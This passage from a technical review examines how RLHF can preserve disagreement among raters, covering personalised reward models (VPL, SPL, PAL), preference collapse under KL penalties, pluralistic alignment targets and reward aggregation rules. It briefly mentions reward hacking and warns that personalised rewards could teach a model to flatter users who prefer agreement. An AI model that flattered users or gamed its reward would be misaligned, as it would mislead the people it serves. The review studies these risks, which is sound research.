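with z drawn from q. The first term rewards good predictions of the user's choices. The second penalises moving away from p(z), a standard normal distribution that stands for a user about whom nothing is known, and w sets the size of the penalty. For a new user, the encoder needs only a few answers, and the policy then responds according to the resulting z.

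Poddar and colleagues found that rewards for different values of z came out on very different scales. Nothing limits the reward gap when a user's choices never conflict, so one user's gap might end at 5 and another's at 50. A policy trained on both would mostly serve the second user. Their solution is to replace the raw reward with the average probability that a response beats others in the data:

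r̃(x, A, z) = average over B of σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z))

Reward gaps of 5 and 50 become win probabilities of 0.993 and almost exactly 1. The new reward is in effect a Borda count for one user. It puts every user's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, so it also discards any real difference in how much two users care.

The encoder's uncertainty can guide which questions to ask. In simulated robot tasks, picking the questions expected to reveal most about z gave the same performance with half as many.

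The main language test used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses that GPT-4 had scored on several qualities. One type of simulated user always chose the more helpful response, and the other the more honest one. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which the types agreed, so a model without information about the user's type could do no better than about 50%. A Bradley-Terry model built on GPT-2 scored 49.8%, and VPL scored 74.7%. With four types, the Bradley-Terry model scored 53.5% and VPL 61.5%. VPL still did better than the baselines when the experimenters flipped a quarter of the answers used to identify each test user.

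This shows that the encoder can infer users' types from their choices when the types are few, consistent and opposed. The users also answered questions from a small fixed pool, as in a survey. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they used synthetic preferences because no large, realistic dataset of diverse users' preferences existed.

### When the reward model ignores the vector

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reran VPL on newer language models and found almost no advantage over a single reward. They attribute this to the encoder giving every user the same distribution, a known problem with this type of model called posterior collapse.

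Early in training, z is mostly noise and the reward network can already predict many choices from the text alone, so it learns to give z little weight. Once z no longer improves predictions, the encoder can raise the training objective only by reducing the KL penalty, which it does by outputting the standard normal distribution for every rater. z then carries no information, and the model is a single reward function again.

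Kim and Kim detect this collapse by inventing an opposite for each user, with every choice reversed. An encoder that uses the choices should produce different outputs for the two. In collapsed runs, the outputs became identical. In a successful run, reversing the choices changed the sign of the average of z but not its variance.

Their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), trains the encoder towards the successful pattern. With μ for the mean of z, ℓ for the logarithm of its variance, and a subscript for the reversed user, the added loss is

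½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

where cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, and η here is the weight of the second term. The first term is 1 when the encoder gives both users the same mean and 0 when the means are opposite.

SPL also reshapes the normal distribution into one that can have several peaks. It shifts z using the part of the encoder's output that reverses when the choices are swapped, and stretches z using the part that stays the same. Finally, it lets z rescale the text's features, so that z has a large effect when it is clear and little effect when it is uncertain.

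The table shows accuracy on two or four simulated user types. "Active" is the share of z's dimensions that vary noticeably between users.

| Types and base model | Bradley-Terry | VPL | SPL | VPL, active | SPL, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, Llama-3.2-3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 88% | 93% |
| Two, Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% | 91% | 97% |
| Four, Llama-3.2-3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% | 0% | 82% |
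| Four, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 0% | 96% |

With four types, VPL collapsed completely and SPL gained about five points. With two types, most of VPL's dimensions were active but accuracy hardly changed, so a vector can vary between users without helping to predict their choices. The Bradley-Terry scores are well above 50% for two types, which suggests that this version of the data still includes pairs on which the types agree. Knowing the user would then improve accuracy less.

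The added loss helped less consistently than the method's name suggests. Removing it lowered performance by three points on the smaller model but only 0.1 on the larger one, where most of the gain came from the reshaping step. SPL also needs a reasonable number of choices from each user. With four types, its lead over Bradley-Terry fell from 4.5 points to 1.2 when Kim and Kim gave it only two to four choices per user.

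### Users as mixtures of prototypes

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, take a middle course between clusters and a separate free vector for each user. They borrow the ideal-point model from psychology, in which a person prefers whichever option lies closer to their own ideal. The population shares K prototype ideals p₁, …, p_K, and user i's ideal is a weighted average of them:

a_i = Σ w_ik · p_k

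The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The chance that user i prefers A to B rises with the squared distance from a_i to B minus the squared distance from a_i to A.

For example, suppose responses are placed on a single scale of length, with one prototype at 0 (very short) and another at 10 (very long). A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal length of 3, so they prefer a response at 4 to one at 1. Clustering would assign this user to the prototype at 0 and predict the opposite preference. In the full method, a network learns the space in which distances are measured, and in one version the prototypes change with the prompt. For a new user, the developer keeps the network and prototypes fixed and learns only the K weights.

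PAL worked well on data into which Chen and colleagues had built disagreement. They simulated users with interests such as art or mathematics, and PAL's accuracy approached 100% once the number of prototypes matched the number of interests. They also added colour filters to pairs of images and simulated users who liked different colours. PAL's accuracy on these pairs was 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model.

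The gain almost disappeared with real raters. The Reddit TL;DR summaries come with a code for each worker, and PAL predicted these workers' choices with 59.3% accuracy using one prototype, 59.7% using five and 59.5% using ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the dataset's creators gave workers a strict rubric and kept those who agreed with the researchers. Chen and colleagues also used a large set of image comparisons, in which different users agreed on 94% of the pairs that more than one had judged. If that explanation is right, we can infer little from the result about how PAL would perform on populations that do disagree, but there is also no evidence that it helps with a real population of this kind.

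### Tests on real raters

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tests VPL and PAL on people who chose their own prompts. Its benchmark covers 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, and 723 participants in the PRISM dataset. It keeps only prompts where personal taste seemed relevant and response pairs on which several AI judges disagreed. The paper's own method has a language model write a short persona from a user's past choices, then adds the persona and some of those choices to an AI judge's prompt.

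| Method | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge, nothing about the user | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| AI judge, user's demographics | 55.0% | 54.1% | – | – |
| AI judge, persona and past choices | 52.1% | 55.2% | 54.8% | 61.6% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 58.2% | 56.7% | 54.9% |
| PAL | 56.8% | 54.2% | 60.6% | 56.7% |

The margins of error are below two points on PRISM but between four and six on Chatbot Arena. VPL's lead on PRISM is therefore probably real, though small. Personalisation doesn't account for all of it, because VPL and PAL trained on comparisons from the same dataset and the AI judges did not. The benchmark is hard by design, and each user supplied little data, a median of 22 pairs on PRISM and seven on Chatbot Arena.

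Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, asked a narrower question about 1,394 PRISM raters, who had scored responses from 0 to 100. Raj kept one shared reward model and fitted each rater's scores as a slope times the reward plus an offset. Fits based on few scores are unreliable, so the method pulls each towards the average:

estimate = ω · (rater's own fit) + (1 − ω) · (average fit), where ω = T/(T + V)

T is the true variance between raters, and V is the uncertainty of the rater's own fit. The rater's own fit gets half the weight if T and V are equal, and 80% if V is a quarter of T.

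This cut the typical error in predicted scores from 25.5 points to 23.3. Accuracy at predicting which response a rater preferred stayed at 68.3%, because a positive slope and an offset cannot change the order of two responses. Most of the gain came from the offsets and appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards. Much of the difference between raters' scores therefore reflects how generously they mark, which a developer should correct for but has no reason to preserve as a difference in values.

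*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tests whether individual variation goes beyond a general tendency. A language model predicted a rater's judgements after seeing a few earlier judgements by that rater or, as a control, by someone else. For harmlessness, the rater's own judgements gave no advantage with one example (0.443 against 0.445) but did with eight (0.501 against 0.460). For helpfulness, the advantage was about 0.04 throughout. The examples therefore carried a little information about the individual. On harmlessness items where at least two of three raters agreed, always guessing a rater's most common label was slightly more accurate (50.2%) than the model (49.0%). The majority label matched individual raters' labels 79.8% of the time, although this figure could not have fallen below 66.7%, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority.

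Larger reward models are not necessarily better at predicting individual users' preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model was less accurate than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three subject areas.

These methods may also perform better than their PRISM results suggest, since *PLURAL* (2026) criticises that dataset for lacking diversity in values and tilting strongly towards Western countries. The Community Alignment dataset, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces, is a better test. Two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, and its creators chose candidate responses that differ more from one another than a model's usual outputs do. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer could check whether predictions for individual raters add up to the right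 vote share on each prompt, which none of the experiments above tested.

### Groups, privacy and people's own views

Critics of group-based rewards point out that people in the same demographic group often disagree, and Raj's data support them. Of six traits, including age, region, education and politics, only gender had a statistically reliable relationship with how raters used the scale, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in their offsets. That result concerns scoring habits, and politics might matter more for which answer people prefer on a political question. MaxMin-RLHF, VPL and PAL can all avoid relying on demographic groups by grouping or describing raters according to their choices.

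Demographic groups are still useful for checking a model's predictions. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that reverses the two figures predicts the overall share of 50% correctly but misrepresents both groups.

Small groups are harder to help because they have little data. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, learning several prototypes from too few choices per user made predictions worse than learning one. Pulling uncertain estimates towards the average, as Raj does, limits such errors, but it treats the raters with the fewest recorded choices most like the average rater. If the worst-off group is also the smallest, the max-min objective trains the policy most heavily on the least reliable reward model, which makes reward hacking more likely. Collecting more choices from members of small groups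 would address both problems, and so would asking each person more informative questions, for example with VPL.

VPL, the method from Poddar and colleagues, needs no demographic information, only several choices from the same person. This gives it a privacy advantage over methods that ask for age or religion. But a vector that predicts someone's choices about politics or health can still reveal their views on those subjects, so developers would have to protect it like other personal data.

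The last worry is that a tailored assistant will tell people what they already believe. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how far responses in Community Alignment agreed with the user. In the English portion, the response a rater chose was more agreeable than the alternative in 16.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%. Raters as a whole therefore barely favoured agreement, which is mildly reassuring. But a personalised reward learns from each rater separately, so it could still favour flattering responses for the minority who prefer agreement.

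A developer might respond by tailoring only style, such as length and tone. Style accounts for much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so this could satisfy many raters. But Ryan and colleagues note that a choice between two responses doesn't by itself show whether the rater was reacting to the content or the presentation. A reward model trained on such choices may learn a rater's politics along with their preference for short answers.

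Even accurate tailoring preserves disagreement only across users. If 60% of people receive answer A to a contested question and 40% receive B, the system's answers overall reflect the population's split, but each person may see only the side they already favour. A single policy that presents both answers would avoid this, but one model would then have to retain a range of responses.

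## Generative models that keep a range of answers

A policy can almost always give the majority's answer even when its reward model captures exactly how raters divide. Developers choose the strength of the KL penalty mainly to prevent reward hacking, without considering vote shares. To get varied answers, they must therefore change the training objective, the sampling method, or the number of policies.

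### How a 60/40 vote becomes a 98/2 policy

In full, the ideal policy for the KL-penalised objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel, leaving

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second part depends on the policy π, and it is largest when π equals π*.

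Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and the starting policy gives each equally often. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so after training the odds of A against B are exp(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the policy answers A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1 they are 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, and it answers A 98.3% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* as π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer y. They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises vote shares to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the ideal policy gives the majority's answer, again from equal starting odds.

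| β | 51/49 vote | 60/40 vote | 80/20 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 52.0% | 69.2% | 94.1% |
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 98.3% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98.2% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Real training usually stops short of this optimum, so these figures show where training is heading, not where every model ends up. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme outcome, in which the policy practically ignores minority preferences. They cite earlier findings that language models often give the dominant opinion more than 99% of the probability.

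Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. *Diverse Preference Learning* attributes it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising expected reward and treats the penalty as merely opposing collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer the starting policy could give keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but at β = 0.01 the minority's answer in the 60/40 case keeps a probability of only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so in practice users will never see it.

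All three accounts fit the same formula. Without a penalty, the policy always gives the top-scoring answer, even if raters preferred it by only 51 to 49. The penalty makes the policy less concentrated on that answer, but β controls both how widely the policy spreads its answers and how closely it follows the starting policy, so a developer cannot adjust one without the other.

### Preference matching

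Setting β to 1 would return 60/40 only if the starting policy gave A and B equally often. If it gave B nine times as often as A, the trained policy would answer A 14% of the time. Xiao and colleagues trace preference collapse mainly to this kind of imbalance in the starting policy. They sampled pairs of responses from starting policies based on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that one response often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's predicted preferences for the same pairs were much more even. Length may explain part of the imbalance. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities (tokens are words or pieces of words), so a long response is usually far less probable than a short one.

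Their remedy, preference matching, starts from the policy they want,

π(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)), summing over all responses y′

and works backwards to the training objective that produces it. For two responses, this target is the Bradley-Terry vote share. Let the objective be the average of r + R(π), where R is an unknown function of a response's probability. At the optimum, r + R(π) + π·R′(π) must have the same value for every response. In the target policy, r equals log π plus a constant, so R(π) + π·R′(π) must equal −log π plus a constant. The solution is

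R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

and the two constants make no difference to which policy is best. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Preference matching therefore means maximising reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy and no reference to the starting policy.

This failed on real text because the starting policy had also kept the output fluent. OPT-1.3B's output had a perplexity of 2,344 after preference matching and about 7 after standard RLHF (lower perplexity indicates more natural text). Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably probable under the starting policy, and use the ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

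The researchers measured success by the divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's predicted vote share. The revised method cut this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. However, Llama's average response more than doubled in length, and its entropy, their measure of diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

Part of the trouble is that the formula treats every string of text as a separate answer. Suppose raters prefer any phrasing of A to any phrasing of B by 60/40, but there are 10 ways to phrase A and 1,000 ways to phrase B. A preference-matching policy would then express A only

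(10 × 0.6)/(10 × 0.6 + 1,000 × 0.4) = 1.5%

of the time. It preserves the vote share between any two strings but not between the two views.

It also cannot restore information that the reward has already lost. In the earlier example, where 55 raters rank A above B above C and 45 rank B above C above A, the fitted scores were 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. A policy that matches those scores gives B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%, although 55% of the raters rank A first and none rank C first.

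### Controlling variety separately

Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into its two parts and give each its own weight. Their method, soft preference learning, maximises

average of r(x, y) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

where H(π) is the entropy and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy gives answers that the starting policy finds improbable. Setting α equal to β restores the ordinary KL penalty. For two answers, the optimum is

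π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

With α = 1, the vote share enters unchanged, and a small β keeps the influence of the starting policy weak. If the starting policy gives B nine times as often as A, β is 0.1, and raters vote 60/40 for A, the trained policy gives A 55% of the time, compared with 87% under standard training with the same β.

Developers already have a simpler way to vary answers, which is to raise the sampling temperature. This flattens the probabilities of each successive token, but one improbable token can derail everything after it. Soft preference learning is equivalent to flattening the probabilities of whole responses, so a better response always stays more probable than a worse one. When Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, a conventionally trained model kept returning to the same name and family relationship. Raising the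 temperature to 1.4 varied the stories but also produced non-words and fragments of code. Soft preference learning varied the details with much less damage to the text.

They then compared the methods on 500 prompts from HH-RLHF, sampling 16 responses to each and plotting three measures of quality against three of diversity. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than the baseline, direct preference optimization with ordinary temperature sampling, on all nine combinations and beat every other sampling method on six. On the hardest grade-school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts each, it outperformed the baseline by 10%, but the baseline did best on easy and medium problems.

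In practice, α worked best somewhere between its usual value and the value that gives proportional answers. Slocum and colleagues suspect that noisy votes are one reason. If 10% of votes went to a bad answer because of misclicks, a proportional policy would give that answer 10% of the time, whereas a sharper policy would drop it. By favoring the majority, standard RLHF therefore removes some errors, but it also removes real minority preferences.

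*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* instead proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability, so that rare outcomes receive a larger reward. The probabilities then settle in proportion to the original rewards. Rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 would give a 60/40 policy, but Bradley-Terry scores would need to be converted first because they can be negative and have no fixed zero.

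Other methods don't use a reward. In group distributional preference optimization, the model first learns how beliefs are distributed in a group, then learns which response people with a given belief prefer. Spectrum Tuning fine-tunes a model on a large collection of tasks with many valid answers, so that it learns to follow the distribution suggested by the examples in its prompt. Verbalized sampling needs no training. It prompts the model for several answers with a probability for each, and the program then picks one. Those probabilities are the model's own estimates, so they may not match a population's vote shares.

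### Three targets

Different applications call for different kinds of range. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three targets:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, usually within a single response. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable.)
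- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a given perspective, such as a culture, a value or a school of thought, when someone asks for it.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Halpern and colleagues build ensembles of several reward functions that together reproduce vote shares. They propose training one policy on each function and using the resulting policies differently for each target.

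| Target | What a user receives on a 60/40 question | How several policies could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | One response that covers both A and B | Ask every policy, then list or combine the answers |
| Steerable | A or B, as requested | Use the policy that best fits the user's stated preference |
| Distributional | A with probability 60%, B with probability 40% | Pick a policy at random according to its weight |

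Only the distributional target needs randomness. A policy that gives the same response every time can still meet the Overton target if that response covers both views. If raters on both sides like a balanced response, even training on a single consensus reward could produce one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that ordinary training is compatible with this target because long chat answers typically include a few perspectives already, but Sorensen and colleagues say that whether RLHF encourages such answers needs further study.

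Overton models require someone to decide which views are reasonable. If a fringe view is included, the model creates false balance by giving it the same space as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. Steering a model toward a group's views can turn into stereotyping. Distributional models repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and for many open-ended questions nobody knows how often people would give each answer.

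Wu and Bodhwani add that success on one target is no evidence of success on another. A model that produces many answers may produce views that nobody in the population holds, and a model that nearly always gives one answer may be accurate if people agree. Their survey matched 29 papers to the three targets and to the populations the papers used as a reference. Of the 38 matches, 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and only four Overton pluralism.

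### What merging policies loses

Running several policies costs memory and computing time, so a developer may want to merge them into one. Suppose two reward functions have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The first values A at 1 and B at 0, the second values A at 0 and B at 1, and both value a compromise C at 0.7. With equal starting odds and β = 0.1, the ideal policies give these answers:

| Method | A | B | C |
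|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of the two policies at random by weight | 57.2% | 38.1% | 4.7% |
| Train one policy on the weighted average reward | 25.9% | 3.5% | 70.5% |

Averaging the two policies' log-probabilities gives exactly the second row. Averaging the two networks' parameters has no such formula, but it also produces a single policy, which may not preserve either view. The compromise may be a better answer than A or B, but it is still a consensus, and the 40% who prefer B would almost never see B.

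Merging the policies' texts can keep every view, but the summary loses the views' proportions unless it states them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that consults several community-specific models, needs another model to write the summary. The paper instead trains one small model with RLHF to write the multi-view answer directly. This removes the need for an ensemble, but the single model must learn which views belong in the answer.

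### Training on survey percentages

When a developer knows how a population answers, the most direct way to match that distribution is to train on the percentages. Jo (2026) did this in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* with Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a very small model. The first dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. In one, 53.8% of respondents said increasing spending on education should be a top priority for the US government. Jo used the survey percentages as soft labels for the probability of each answer letter.

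The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's, where lower is better.

| Model | Distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, training questions | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, unseen questions | 0.13 |

A score of 0.11 can't be achieved on new questions this way, because choosing a temperature for each question requires knowing its true percentages. The fine-tuned model came close to 0.11 on questions it had never seen. When Jo trained on one topic and tested on another, the match improved for almost every pair of topics. It improved most when the topics were related, as with politics and trust in institutions.

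Open-ended answers were harder. The second dataset comes from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as "Besides books, name something people read." Jo sampled 100 answers per question and grouped those with similar meanings. On about 30% of questions, none of the original model's answers matched any of the public's. Training cut this to 20% on unseen questions. On average, the trained model's distribution of answers still differed from the public's by 0.67 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), about 0.07 less than before training.

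The side effects were hard to predict. Training on OpinionQA lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test, while training on *Family Feud* raised it. The *Family Feud* model also left about one in three stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines. Its jokes were more varied than the original model's, so variety alone is a poor measure of quality. These results come from one small model, and larger ones may do better.

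Matching the percentages is also a different goal from giving a particular user a good answer. Suppose 60% of users want A and 40% want B, and each user asks once. A policy that answers in those proportions gives a user what they want with probability

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

A policy that always answers A satisfies the 60% of users who prefer it, and a steerable one that knows each user's preference could satisfy everyone. Proportional sampling gives the minority their preferred answer 40% of the time instead of never, but the majority then get theirs only 60% of the time. Proportional sampling makes more sense for simulating a survey, or for a writer who wants to sample many ideas, than for a single request for advice.

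### How alike open-ended answers are

Several policies give a range of answers only if the policies differ, and separately developed language models may differ less than one would expect. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot. They chose 100 of these and had each model they tested answer each one 50 times. To compare the answers, they converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the similarity of each pair of embeddings, where 1 means identical.

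Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. With min-p sampling, a method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs were still above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues warn that an ensemble of different models may therefore add little real diversity.

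The size of the effect is in dispute. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of randomly paired answers, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference for the scale. But most of these pairs answer different questions, so they would differ even if every model had the same opinions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison, pairing answers that express different ideas in response to the same question. These pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a question and a style accounts for much of the similarity but not all of it.

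Counting ideas shows more clearly how varied the answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared it to a river. In answers that Jiang and colleagues supplied from 43 of their own models, the figure was 90.2%. Most answers therefore shared one idea, but there was also a long tail of rarer ones. "Time is a river" is a very old human metaphor, and neither study measured how people answer the same questions, so it is unknown whether the models are less varied than the population.

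The same experiment shows how varied wording can be mistaken for varied ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts designed to encourage originality, across twelve topics. The most effective told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With this prompt, one measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in rose from 13.8 to 44.8, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, but the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled.

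An embedding measure could therefore reward a policy for expressing the majority's view in many different ways. To test whether a model preserves disagreement, researchers have to identify the positions in its answers and compare them with the positions people hold.

### Scoring answers that divide raters

Jiang and colleagues also tested how well automatic scorers handle open-ended answers. They collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 responses, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. They compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six leading reward models and four AI judges. The scores correlated substantially less with the human ratings on responses that people rated about equally and on those they disagreed about. A policy trained on such scores could learn to favour one answer strongly when people like several equally well.

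Some of that drop is a statistical effect. If the average ratings in a group of responses are close together, a scorer's ordinary errors hide the small differences between them, and the correlation falls even if the scorer is as accurate as usual. Selecting responses of similar quality brings the averages close together. Selecting divisive ones may do so too, because split ratings tend to average near the middle of the scale.

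The comparison also used only the average rating, so it did not test whether any scorer could predict how much people's ratings varied. The same data could be used to test this for distributional reward models. With 25 ratings per response, estimates of that variation would be much less noisy than estimates from the three to five ratings in HelpSteer2.

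## Choosing between a consensus reward and preserved disagreement

Suppose a developer knows exactly how a population scores two answers. Everyone gives a bland answer 0.5, while 60% of people give a contested answer +2 and the other 40% give it −1. Reinforcement learning uses one number per answer, so the developer must either choose a rule for combining these scores into a single reward or train more than one policy.

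| Rule | Contested answer | Bland answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Median | 2 | 0.5 |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.28 | 0.5 |
| Average of the worst half of the scores | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 10% quantile | −1 | 0.5 |
| Worst case | −1 | 0.5 |

The contested answer ranks above the bland one under the mean and the median, but below it under every cautious rule in the table. The average of the worst half is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the lowest fraction α of outcomes, with α = 0.5. CVaR equals the mean at α = 1, and here the contested answer ranks higher only if α is above 0.8.

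A standard Bradley-Terry reward model uses none of these rules. If the training data contain only these two answers, the contested one wins with 60% of the votes. If the data also include a third answer that everyone scores at 0, the bland answer has the higher Borda count, 0.7 against 0.6 for the contested one. A standard reward model may therefore already be cautious, but how cautious depends on which answers are in the data.

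### Arguments for the mean, and its rivals

The best-known argument for the mean comes from the economist John Harsanyi. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises his theorem, which assumes that individuals and society both rank gambles consistently, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities, which gives the same order as the mean. *The Sign Estimator* notes that its own utilities describe definite outcomes, not gambles, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. A bigger practical obstacle is that everyone's utilities must be on the same scale before they can be summed, and votes don't provide that scale.

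*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) argues that optimising the mean aligns a model with a "fictitious average human" and ignores the tails, where harm occurs. It proposes objectives that also depend on the variance and the worst outcomes. "Tail" has a different meaning in the risk-averse RLHF that *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, where it is the worst fraction of the responses a policy produces. Improving that tail protects users from an occasional terrible response, but it doesn't protect a minority who dislike a response that the reward model scores highly.

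A worst-case rule over raters doesn't always help the minority either. In the earlier example of the college-application assistant, 80% of users lose 1 from hearing about the Pell Grant and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 10. Leaving the grant out scores 0 with everyone and mentioning it scores −1 at worst, so the worst-case rule selects the response that leaves it out. Subtracting 10 from the low-income students' scores for both responses changes no votes, but it reverses the rule's selection, because leaving the grant out now scores −10 at worst and mentioning it still scores −1. The mean score is 1.2 higher for mentioning the grant in both cases.

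The developer can also avoid choosing one answer for everybody. In the next table, one hypothetical policy always gives the contested answer from earlier, and another always gives the bland one.

| What users receive | The 60% | The 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested answer for everyone | 2 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Bland answer for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One of the two policies, at random by weight | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.68 |
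| The policy that suits each user | 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Two policies are clearly better than one only if the system can predict which one a user would want. Choosing between them at random preserves the 60/40 split in the system's answers, but leaves the average user worse off than giving everyone the contested answer. MaxMin-RLHF, which trains one policy for the worst-off group, would give everyone the bland answer.

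### From the worst case to the mean

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives one formula that links the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty:

r̃ = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

The average runs over the possible scores r of a response, and r̃ is the single reward that the policy trains on. To derive it, imagine an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of scores, p, with a worse one, Q, but must pay β · KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The adversary picks the Q that makes the average score plus this payment as low as possible. The solution is

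Q(r) ∝ p(r) · exp(−r/β)

and substituting it back gives the formula. A large β makes changes expensive, so Q stays close to p and r̃ is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and r̃ becomes the worst case.

If the scores are normally distributed, the formula simplifies to the mean minus σ²/(2β), where σ² is the variance. The variance penalty that Coste and colleagues tested on ensembles is therefore a special case, with λ equal to 1/(2β). The table shows both versions applied to the contested answer.

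| β | Share of people who dislike the answer, according to the adversary | r̃ | Mean minus σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 40% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3.7 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | −0.91 | −10.0 |

At β = 3.7 the adversary has exactly reversed the 60/40 split, and the two answers tie. Below that, the bland answer wins.

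*A Unifying Lens* sets this β equal to the strength of the KL penalty on the policy for simplicity, though it acknowledges that the two serve different purposes. This choice matters a great deal because developers usually set the KL penalty at 0.1 or less, where the formula gives almost the worst-case reward (unless the rewards are on a much smaller scale than in this example). The normal-curve version gives −10 at β = 0.1, although nobody scored the answer below −1. The paper points out this overshoot but still recommends that version as the default, because small ensembles estimate the finer details of a distribution badly. Their variance estimates are also poor. With five members, the typical error is 71% of the true variance. The paper is theoretical and tests none of this on a trained model.

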